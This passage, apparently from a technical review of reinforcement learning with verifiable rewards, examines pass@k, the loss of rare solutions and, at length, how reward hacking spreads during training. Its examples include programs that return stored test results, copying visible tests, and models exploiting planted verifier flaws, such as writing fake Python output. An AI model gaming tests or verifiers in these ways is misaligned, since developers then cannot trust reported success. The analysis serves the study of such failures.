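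Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this method in mathematics, because a model gets hundreds of chances to guess. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one right answer came with valid reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 out of 25. On AIME, the counts were five out of six for the base model, after the researchers excluded one ambiguous case, and four out of six for the trained model.

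This is good evidence that base models can really solve some problems they nearly always fail. It is weaker evidence about the crossing, because six AIME problems are very few and a lead of a few points at large k could still come from lucky guesses on other problems, where nobody read the responses.

### Counting only sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the check to every response by using a language model as the judge. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before it, are correct. The paper compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained using DAPO.

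The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data had been collected. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva was too different from the training problems, which were all math problems with integer answers.

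The judge had only eight billion parameters and had been trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek-R1 model, so it may have been biased towards the trained model's style of reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each response and checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. The trained model also scored well when a response counted only if all the verdicts on it were favourable. Random errors by the judge are therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but requiring unanimous verdicts would not remove a consistent bias towards one style.

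They also offer a theorem to explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let c be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, s the probability that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and u the same probability for unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

- sound reasoning: (1 − c)(s − u)/σ
- unsound reasoning: −c(s − u)/σ

If s is greater than u, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one. Wen and colleagues call this condition logical coherence.

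The theorem is compatible with giving every pass equal credit. In the earlier four-option question, where c = 0.1, s = 1 and u = 0.25, the average advantage is 1.44 for reasoning and −0.16 for guessing. A correct guess also gets 1.44, and the average for guessing is negative only because three guesses in four fail.

An exploit can reverse the condition. If programs that return stored test results pass nine times in ten and honest programs pass six times in ten, u is greater than s. Both signs then change, so the same formulas favour the exploit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that logical coherence may not always hold, because a bias from pretraining can lead to the right answer through wrong reasoning, which training may then reinforce.

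In their own training run, the reasoning improved slowly. On questions that the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts, nearly all answers were right after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of responses still contained flawed reasoning. The average share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose throughout the run, though on the harder questions it rose more slowly than the share of answers that were right.

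### Whether training can reach new solutions

Wen and colleagues cite two other studies, both from 2025, that challenge the result of Yue and colleagues using ordinary pass@k. ProRL, which trained for much longer than usual, reported new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts, with a persistent lead on recent coding problems.

*AuXSpec* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model that writes formal specifications for programs with the same model after reinforcement learning (RL). After 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the RL model had solved 96.3% and the starting model 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256. However, the gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage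 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the RL model had few problems left to solve.

When reinforcement learning begins also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@32. The paper's hypothesis is that the worked solutions had already taught the model what it would otherwise have had to discover. However, 32 attempts are too few to rule out the starting checkpoint overtaking the trained model at larger k.

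*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through a standard run. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Updates on only the hardest group of problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates on easier groups could lower it.

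A model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed 256 times. If it solves the problem once in 500 attempts on average, a test with 256 attempts misses the solution about 60% of the time, and a second test could find it with no training in between. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore also counts the problems that only the base model solves, which gives a rough idea of how many differences come from chance. It divides the gain in pass@1 into finishing more responses, more reliably solving problems the base model could already solve, and solving new ones, and concludes that new problems rarely contribute. It cites an earlier count in which only 0–1% of problems in two mathematics benchmarks were solvable by the trained model alone, with up to 1,024 attempts.

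*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the sharpening view. It finds that training changes the distribution of final outputs but does not reshape the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is only one kind of representation, so a model could still have learned something new elsewhere.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why raising pass@1 could lower pass@k at large k. In its model, training shifts probability among strategies that many tasks share. Suppose one strategy solves most tasks but never a certain hard one, while another is worse on most tasks but solves the hard one in 10% of attempts. If training cuts the use of the second strategy from 50% to 5% of attempts, success on the hard task falls from 5% to 0.5%, and pass@256 on that task falls from nearly 100% to about 72%. The paper's title claims that every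 gain in pass@1 brings such a loss, but the model keeps each strategy's success rate fixed, so training cannot improve a strategy or produce a new one. The result in *AuXSpec* also shows no such loss at up to 256 attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the crossing to lost problems, especially ones the base model could solve only occasionally. It proposes protecting those problems during training. According to the paper, this preserves what the base model can do, but going beyond that requires something else, such as search, tools or learning from another model. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from another model can take a model further. A small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well above its base model at every k.

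The work from 2026 leaves little support for the strongest claim on either side. Training can extend the set of problems a model solves within a few hundred attempts, so the base model's performance is not a strict upper bound. But most of the measured improvement seems to come from problems the base model could already solve sometimes, and pass@k at large k often falls after training.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would eventually contain a right answer, so what a model "can already do" depends on how many attempts it gets. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limits of standard training to the low chance of sampling rare solutions. A solution that the model writes once in 100,000 attempts has only about a 0.3% chance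 of appearing in 320. Such a solution can still become common if practice on easier tasks first makes it more likely, which is the idea behind a curriculum.

### Rare answers that lose ground

A rare solution can appear in a group and pass, yet become no more likely after training. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found this in theorem proving with the Lean proof checker, which accepts only complete, valid proofs. They trained a model on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each. GRPO raised the chance of solving a theorem within k attempts for k up to 16, but at large k the trained model did worse than the one it started from.

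To see why, He and colleagues took the first 800 training problems and ranked the attempts at each by their probability under the starting model. By the end of training, the common valid proofs had usually become more probable, but the rarest almost never had. Equal advantages therefore do not guarantee equal increases in probability. The researchers point out that GRPO's objective does not favour common proofs, and they suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns the objective into parameter changes.

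Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward for a valid proof by up to 25% if the proof was among the more probable attempts in its group. With this reward, a stronger KL penalty and two optimisation passes over each batch, the model solved 8,065 of the training problems during the run, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the starting model without training. Success at large k also improved, but success at one and two attempts fell slightly.

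A rare solution can also lose ground because it does not appear in the group at all. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the probability that a group of N rollouts produces an update but contains no example of a particular rare solution. If the model passes with probability μ and writes the rare solution with probability τ, it is

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

In such a group, the update raises the probability of the accepted responses it contains. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, a rare solution missing from the group can become less likely even as the model's overall success rate rises.

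Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution, so the risk is greatest in between. The second column of the table gives this probability for a task with μ = 50% and τ = 1%. The other columns show the average mathematics scores of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Plyusov and colleagues trained with each group size:

| Rollouts per group | Chance of an update without the rare solution (example) | Measured pass@1 | Measured pass@256 |
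|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@256 is lowest for groups of eight, which is also the group size with the highest risk in the example. This match is partly luck, since other values of μ and τ would put the peak elsewhere. Plyusov and colleagues claim only that the overall pattern is similar.

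The formula also cannot fully explain the fall in pass@256. If a common solution to a task already passes half the time, losing a rare one has almost no effect on whether 256 attempts include a pass. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes where the reward accepted only one sequence of moves, and pass@k could still fall. The models must have lost the only accepted answer to some mazes while improving on others.

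The F-GRPO method reduces the weight of groups in which many rollouts pass. With groups of eight, it raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. The same change to CISPO, another group-relative method, gave a pass@256 of 76.8%. The base model's pass@256 on the same benchmarks was 70.5%, so whether the trained model scored above or below it depended on the training settings. On benchmarks outside mathematics, though, every reported trained version of this model stayed below the base model's 70.7%.

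Both remedies favour something rare, either a response or a task that the model seldom passes. This is safe in Lean, because any proof that Lean accepts is valid, however rare it is. In the running example, with its ten test lists, a rare accepted program may be an exploit, and the unlikeliness reward would favour it as much as an equally rare genuine solution.

### What a rise in pass@1 can mean

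Ordinary pass@k counts exploits as well as genuine solutions. Suppose, as before, that a model solves the list task correctly in 0.6% of its attempts and passes with an exploit in another 0.4%. Two training runs then each raise pass@1 from 1% to 95%, one almost entirely through running-total programs and the other entirely through stored results. Pass@256 rises from 92% to nearly 100% in both, so a developer can't distinguish the runs by these scores. If only correct programs count, pass@256 starts at about 79%, then rises to nearly 100% in the first run but could fall to zero in the second.

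More attempts make this problem worse, because an exploit needs to work only once. An exploit that passes in 0.4% of attempts has about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 256 attempts, so the base model's score at large k may be inflated as well. A model can hardly pass every unit test by guessing, which is why Yue and colleagues consider pass@k reliable for code, but a program that returns stored results can pass without guessing.

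The reward curve that developers watch during training has the same weakness. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking among several failures that developers cannot tell apart using this curve alone. One of its diagnostics checks for a growing gap between the training reward and a separate evaluation. Mroueh's formula has the same limitation. If an exploit is the only thing that passes, and it passes once in a hundred attempts, the formula predicts the same rise as for a genuine solution that passes equally often.

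## Which strategy wins when several pass

Mroueh's formula gives the total probability of passing but not how that probability is divided among the accepted responses. If the model can pass the list task with either a running-total program or stored results, the split between the two determines whether training has taught it anything useful. This split is easier to follow if rollouts are grouped by strategy, meaning a recurring way of responding, such as keeping a running total, returning stored results or guessing. A strategy's pass rate is the fraction of its rollouts that the verifier accepts.

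### Pass rates and the exploit that never fails

By the formulas of Wen and colleagues, averaging over many rollouts weeds out guesses that usually fail, but it also favours an exploit over an honest method that passes less often. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed strategies. Strategy i has a weight wᵢ, which is the probability that the model uses it, and an average reward rᵢ. The weights come from adjustable scores called logits through the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to exp(logit). Under the exact policy gradient, which averages the update over all possible rollouts, each logit changes at the rate

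wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

where R is the model's average reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every strategy with less than the best average reward eventually disappears. If several strategies tie for the best, the ones with larger starting weights pull further ahead of the others.

Suppose honest programs pass 90% of the time because some contain bugs, while stored results always pass. The theorem then predicts that the exploit will completely replace honest programs, however rare it was at first.

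This could take a very long time. If these are the only two strategies, the formula implies that an exploit starting at 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 10%. The exploit starting at 1% also takes ten times as long as a solution that starts at 1% and competes only with failures, because its edge in pass rate is a tenth as large. A real run might end first, or the honest method might improve, which the theorem doesn't allow for. If training removes the bugs from honest programs, they also pass every time, and the exploit loses its edge.

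### One solution and one exploit

When both strategies always pass, their pass rates can't determine which one wins. The outcome can be calculated for a model with only three strategies: a genuine solution, written in 2% of attempts, an exploit, written in 1%, and failures, which make up the other 97%. Moya and colleagues give the equations for such a model. The numbers that follow are a new calculation from those equations, not results from their paper.

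Let s be the probability of the solution, e the probability of the exploit, and p = s + e the probability of acceptance. The three logits change at these rates:

- solution: s(1 − p)
- exploit: e(1 − p)
- failure: −p(1 − p)

Each accepted rollout gets the same credit, but the model writes the solution twice as often as the exploit, so the solution's logit rises twice as fast. The ratio of solutions to exploits therefore rises above 2 to 1, whereas equal increases in the logits would leave it unchanged. The logarithm of the ratio grows at the rate (1 − p)(s − e), so the solution's lead over the exploit causes that lead to grow.

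Throughout training, exp(−exploit logit) minus exp(−solution logit) stays constant, and so does the sum of the three logits. Together, these constants determine the split between exploits and solutions at any acceptance rate, so there is no need to simulate the training steps. GRPO's division by σ changes how fast the model reaches a given acceptance rate but not the split at that rate, because σ depends only on the acceptance rate.

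| Acceptance | Strategy that starts at 2% | Strategy that starts at 1% | Hacked share if the exploit starts at 1% | Hacked share if the exploit starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 27% | 73% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 7.1% | 14% | 86% |
| 62% | 54.6% | 7.4% | 12% | 88% |
| 80% | 73.3% | 6.7% | 8% | 92% |
| 96% | 92.3% | 3.7% | 4% | 96% |

If the solution has the larger starting share, it reaches about 73% when the acceptance rate is 80% and about 92% when it is 96%. The exploit still grows from 1% to more than 7% before it declines. For much of this successful run, accepted errors become more common even as the hacked share of accepted outputs falls.

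Swapping the starting shares makes the exploit win instead. Correctness first rises from 1% to about 7.4%, because training moves the model away from failures and both accepted strategies gain. It peaks when acceptance reaches about 62%, then falls to 3.7% by the time acceptance reaches 96%. The reward curve is the same in both runs.

Moya and colleagues prove when such a decline occurs under exact gradient training. With q as the hacked share, correctness falls while acceptance rises if and only if, at some moment,

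p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. In the swapped run, the hacked share grows from the start, but the loss exceeds the gain only after the peak.

At 96% acceptance, the swapped run still produces the genuine solution more often than it did before training. The solution's frequency drops below its original 1% only when acceptance passes about 99.7%. Someone who sampled the trained model many times and checked the programs would probably find the genuine solution, but a user who asks once would almost certainly get the exploit.

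Chance matters too, because real training uses finite groups, though larger groups reduce the randomness. With the solution at 2% and the exploit at 1%, the first accepted rollout is an exploit one time in three. If that rollout produces a large enough update, the exploit can overtake the solution before the solution appears. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this randomness to genetic drift, in which chance alone makes one variant more common in a small population.

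### Why a better-than-chance verifier is not enough

Rad and colleagues study how many verifier errors training can tolerate. They group responses to a task into recurring modes, much like the strategies here, and describe training with an equation from evolutionary biology called the replicator equation:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − average f)

Here pᵢ is the share of mode i and fᵢ is its fitness, so modes with above-average fitness gain share. Under GRPO, a mode's fitness depends on both its current share and its advantage, which is why a common correct mode outgrows a rare one.

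They measure the verifier's quality by Youden's index, J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the fraction of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong responses that it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often has J = 0. With one correct and one wrong mode, the share w of wrong responses changes, apart from a constant factor, at the rate

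−(J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

Wrong responses steadily disappear if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is above zero, verifier errors mainly slow learning down rather than change where it ends up.

They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. A test harness judged each program, and the researchers then flipped some verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt. After two passes through the training problems, the averages over five runs were:

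| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The model improved in every setting with J above zero and collapsed in the one with J below zero. At J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The formula predicts this for hard tasks, because frequent false acceptances increase σ. For a task with a 12.8% success rate, it predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast when all the errors are false rejections as when they are all false acceptances. Because training was short, Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

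Random flips also leave the model no exploit to learn. In the setting with 70% false acceptances, every wrong program has the same 70% chance of passing, so stored results do no better than any other wrong answer. A real test suite always accepts some wrong programs and never accepts others, so a model can learn to write the kind that passes.

In the three-strategy model with the swapped starting shares, the verifier accepts every genuine solution, so its true-positive rate is 100%. At first, only 2% of wrong responses are exploits, so J is 0.98 and the verifier is excellent by this measure. As the exploit spreads, it makes up more of the wrong responses, so the false-positive rate rises even though the tests never change. J falls to 0.41 at 62% acceptance, 0.21 at 80% and 0.04 at 96%. J stays above zero throughout, but correctness still falls after its peak and the exploit wins.

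Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training and argue that the sign of J still gives the direction of learning at each moment. This rule fails in the swapped run because their derivation also assumes that all wrong modes earn the same average reward. J compares correct responses with the average over all wrong responses, which include exploits that always pass and failures that never do. A correct response can therefore do better than that average and still lose to the exploit.

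Under their assumption, wrong modes even out over time, since training pushes hardest against the most common one. Correct modes become less even, and the one with the largest starting share usually wins. An exploit that always passes earns the same rewards as a correct mode, so the equation for correct modes also applies to it. Replacing "correct" with "accepted" in that equation gives the same splits as the table for the three-strategy model.

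J is therefore useful for random errors. If a verifier makes repeatable errors, a measurement taken before training reflects only the wrong responses that the untrained model tends to write.

### How failures can help an exploit

In the three-strategy model, an exploit gains on the genuine solution only if it starts out more common. In a real model, responses share parameters, so an update to one response also changes others, and an exploit that starts out less common can still win.

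Moya and colleagues derive a general condition for this. For each group of responses, they take the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this logarithm fastest. Call these directions d(solution), d(error) and d(failure), where "error" means any accepted error. Under exact gradient training, the hacked share q grows if and only if

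[d(error) − d(solution)] · [d(solution) − d(failure)] + q‖d(error) − d(solution)‖² > 0

The dot is the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree, and the double bars denote length. The q term, called hack bias, is never negative. It grows with the hacked share because errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. The inner product, called correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the direction that favours solutions over failures also favours errors over solutions.

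In the three-strategy model, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. Their sum, 2q − 1, is positive only if q exceeds 50%, so swapping the starting shares reverses the outcome.

Moya and colleagues then tested a model with shared parameters in a contextual bandit, a simplified learning problem in which the model makes one choice per task and receives a reward immediately. Each of the eight tasks had 48 possible responses, divided equally among correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Four adjustable parameters controlled the probabilities of all the responses, so an update from one task affected the other seven. Every run began with an acceptance rate of two-thirds.

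In this setting, the leakage at the start is −1 and the hack bias is 4q. The threshold is therefore only 25%, and an exploit can gain even when correct responses outnumber it nearly three to one. The three runs fit this threshold:

| Starting hacked share | Leakage plus hack bias at the start | Correctness as acceptance rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 | Rises |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Rises, then falls |
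| 0.5 | 1.0 | Falls throughout |

The run that started at 0.3 had more than twice as many correct responses as accepted errors, and correctness still ended up falling.

The rejected responses also affected the outcome. In further runs that all started at 0.3, Moya and colleagues changed only the rejected responses' features, the numbers through which the shared parameters act on each response. In one version, the rejected responses resembled correct ones more closely, the starting leakage was +1, and correctness began to fall early. In another, they resembled the accepted errors, the leakage was −3, and correctness rose throughout.

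Training pushes the model away from whatever its failures have in common. If most failures resemble the correct responses, this push also works against those responses and gives the exploit a relative advantage. Programming tasks could have this structure, because a failed honest program usually looks much more like a working one than like a list of stored results. The bandit doesn't show how strong the effect is in a language model.

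The condition describes only the current moment, and the directions change as the model learns. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. In the bandit, updates of ordinary size stayed close to the smooth path, with errors of about 0.01 at the largest learning rate. But those updates used exact gradients, which aren't available in language-model training.

### When both strategies keep their starting ratio

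In Mroueh's version of GRPO, unlike in the three-strategy model, a 2-to-1 ratio of solutions to exploits never changes, because training multiplies the starting probability of every accepted response by the same factor. At 96% acceptance, solutions would make up 64% of responses and exploits 32%. If exploits started out twice as common as solutions, the share of correct responses would rise to 32% and never fall, but exploits would still make up two-thirds of accepted responses.

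The KL penalty preserves the ratio. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy under the usual form of this penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends only on that response's reward. In the three-strategy model, the gradient instead adjusts each logit in proportion to how often the model uses that strategy, which favours the more common one.

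Neither version describes a real network exactly. In the Lean experiments by He and colleagues, common valid proofs usually became more probable and the rarest almost never did, which fits the three-strategy model better. A strong KL penalty can keep more of the original variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that with the strongest penalty tested, a half-billion-parameter model kept its original variety of solutions on the PantryPlan task and had a pass@8 of 82.5%. On the MathIR task, the same penalty left pass@8 at only 20.7%. A method that rehearsed stored verified solutions reached 81.6% there, though with less variety.

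A penalty that preserves rare solutions also preserves rare exploits, but it is much less effective at preserving either one when the other passes more often. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves, for a different form of KL penalty, that the strategy with the highest reward still gets nearly all the probability if its lead is large compared with the penalty's weight. For example, suppose the exploit always passes and honest programs pass nine times in ten. If the exploit starts at 1% of responses and the penalty has a weight of 0.01, the paper's bound implies that the exploit makes up at least 90% of responses at the optimum.

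*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to maximising average reward. A KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing its cause. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, which makes each outcome's final probability proportional to its reward. If the solution and the exploit count as two outcomes with equal rewards, each would get half of the responses. This would prevent a common exploit from displacing a rare solution, but it would also raise a rare exploit to 50%.

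Training also doesn't correct the ratio of solutions to exploits once every response passes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that, for a softmax model, the expected update is zero at any ratio if all the answers in use have equal payoffs.

### Strategies that work on many tasks

The three-strategy model has one task, but a real training set can have thousands, and an exploit may work on many of them. Suppose the model stores test results in 0.01% of its rollouts, and this exploit passes on all 10,000 tasks in the training set. With groups of 16, one pass through the set produces 160,000 rollouts, of which 16 on average will use the exploit. Each of these gets GRPO's largest weight, 3.87, if every other rollout in its group fails.

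A solution that works on only one task has far fewer chances to appear. If the model writes it in 1% of attempts at that task, it should appear about once in six passes through the training set. If it is as rare as the exploit, at 0.01%, it should appear about once in 625 passes. Training on other tasks reinforces it only if their solutions use a similar method.

The 16 appearances matter most if the model learns something common to them, such as looking for the tests and copying their results, which would carry over to other tasks. An update that only made the stored results for the list task more likely wouldn't carry over to a sorting task, because those numbers are useless there.

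Barzdukas and colleagues show that when training selects a strategy on some tasks, it can change behaviour on others. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to respond to multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one, it called itself Alice, answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. In the other, it called itself Bob and did the reverse. The fine-tuned model used each name about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone, with a reward for correct answers, then made it almost always respond as Alice. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the two sets differed only in their labels.

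The model still answered those questions under the other label, so it had not lost the ability. Training had changed which strategy it used, even on questions that never appeared during reinforcement learning. The same pattern occurred in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when the strategies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of in a label. But the researchers deliberately built the two strategies and tied each to an obvious marker. An exploit that a model discovers for itself may not transfer as cleanly.

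Genuine skills can spread in the same way. Testing a program on an empty list helps with many tasks, and training may reinforce the habit on all of them. In the theorem of Barzdukas and colleagues, a strategy's success depends on its average reward over the whole training set. Suppose honest programming passes on 40% of the tasks, and copying test results passes on the 70% whose tests the model can read. If the model has to use one strategy everywhere, the exploit wins, and the model stops solving even the tasks it could have solved honestly.

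A model that can choose a strategy for each task might keep programming honestly where that works. But on a task it can't solve, only the exploit passes, so it gets all the credit. If the training set has many such tasks and the model can read the tests, an exploit has many chances to become common before it competes with a genuine solution.

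## What training runs show about the spread of exploits

In theory, an exploit should spread if it passes more often than genuine solutions do, or if it passes on many tasks. To test this in a training run, researchers need to know how often the model uses the exploit before and after training, and how many of its responses actually solve the task. Most of the experiments so far use tasks whose answers can be checked easily and exactly. The researchers keep that check out of the reward and plant a weakness in the verifier.

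### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to work out sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact comparison with the right answer measured real performance. The reward came from the same comparison with one planted error, such as accepting any response that contains a certain word. Training used DAPO for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts for each. The researchers then tested the models on 500 new problems:

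| Planted error | Correct answers, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | Correct answers, OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
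| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as Rad and colleagues also found. Wrongly rejecting a particular format also mostly delayed learning, because a model can learn to avoid that format. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

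Wrongly accepting answers did more harm when the errors followed a pattern. With the 10% tolerance, almost every rollout passed by about step 50. A group in which every rollout passes produces no update, so both models reached what Egashira and colleagues call a plateau, well below their level with a clean verifier.

The verifier treated the words "Certainly" and "python" the same way, yet "Certainly" led to a plateau and "python" led to a collapse. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. With "python", they wrote something like Python code and made up its output.

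The collapse also left the model unable to solve most of the problems it could solve before. With 16 attempts per problem, untrained Qwen3 solved 86.2% of the problems, and the model trained with "python" solved 4.0%. The model trained with "Certainly" still solved 90.0%, close to the 91.0% after clean training. For OLMo, the gap between "Certainly" and clean training was larger, at 82.6% against 96.2%.

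### Why some patterns faded

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern t, such as a word or phrase:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

A*(y) is the group-relative advantage response y would have received from a perfect verifier. A positive C(t) means responses with the pattern are right more often than the other responses to the same problems.

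Suppose that four of the 16 responses in a group are correct. With a perfect verifier, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If a phrase occurs in four responses and three of them are correct, the phrase's conditional advantage is about 1.15. If only one of the four is correct, the conditional advantage is zero, because responses with the phrase are correct at the same rate as the whole group. If all four are wrong, the conditional advantage is −0.58.

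The researchers tested this with three-word phrases. They sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model, kept phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them, and dropped phrases with symbols or numbers. Of the remaining 149, they used all 30 with a positive conditional advantage and about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Each phrase got its own training run, in which the verifier accepted any response containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern:

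| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final rate of correct answers | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | Uses the phrase while adding correctly |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeats the prompt and gives no answer |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | Uses the phrase while adding correctly |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Answers correctly without the phrase |

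Phrases that appeared with correct answers tended to spread, whether common or rare, and performance levelled off. Common phrases that appeared with wrong answers led to collapse. Rare phrases that appeared with wrong answers tended to fade, and the model learned arithmetic almost as if the verifier were perfect.

The phrase faded even though responses containing "let me verify" always passed. Under the theorem of Barzdukas and colleagues, the phrase would eventually dominate if pass rates stayed fixed, but here the pass rate of honest arithmetic rose from about 20% to about 90%. The exploit's advantage is large early on, and it probably has to become common before honest work catches up. A phrase in 13% of responses could do this, but one in 6% did not.

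Several other runs fit this explanation. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only half the time, the models no longer exploited the word, and training was only slightly slower than normal. When it accepted them 80% of the time, Qwen3 began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. In both cases, the exploit had a smaller advantage over honest solutions, and honest solutions could overtake it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it.

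The initial rate of false acceptance did not reliably predict how much a verifier's errors harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrongly accepted answers, so that the verifier wrongly accepted only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low. This lowered the initial rate but led to worse final performance, probably because training now pushed the model's estimates steadily in one direction.

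"Rare" in these runs means about 5% of attempts, which is much more common than one in a hundred or a thousand. The phrase experiment also had only one run per phrase, and 18 of the runs hit a time limit before reaching the planned 300 steps. The main results are better supported, since they held across three random seeds and the same three outcomes appeared in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

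### Honest errors in a real test suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines the errors of a test suite that people use, rather than an artificial verifier that accepts every response with a certain word. MBPP originally had about three tests per task, and an extension called MBPP+ adds roughly a hundred more. Zhang trained a programming model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward and keeping everything else the same. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds, and Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

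About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The model trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than the model trained on the extra tests, but it scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 tasks kept out of training. The 90% interval for this gap runs from −0.42 to 0.74. Both models improved, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by about 1.6 points on another benchmark. The experiment could not reliably detect a true gap smaller than 1.5 points, so the damage was small but not necessarily zero.

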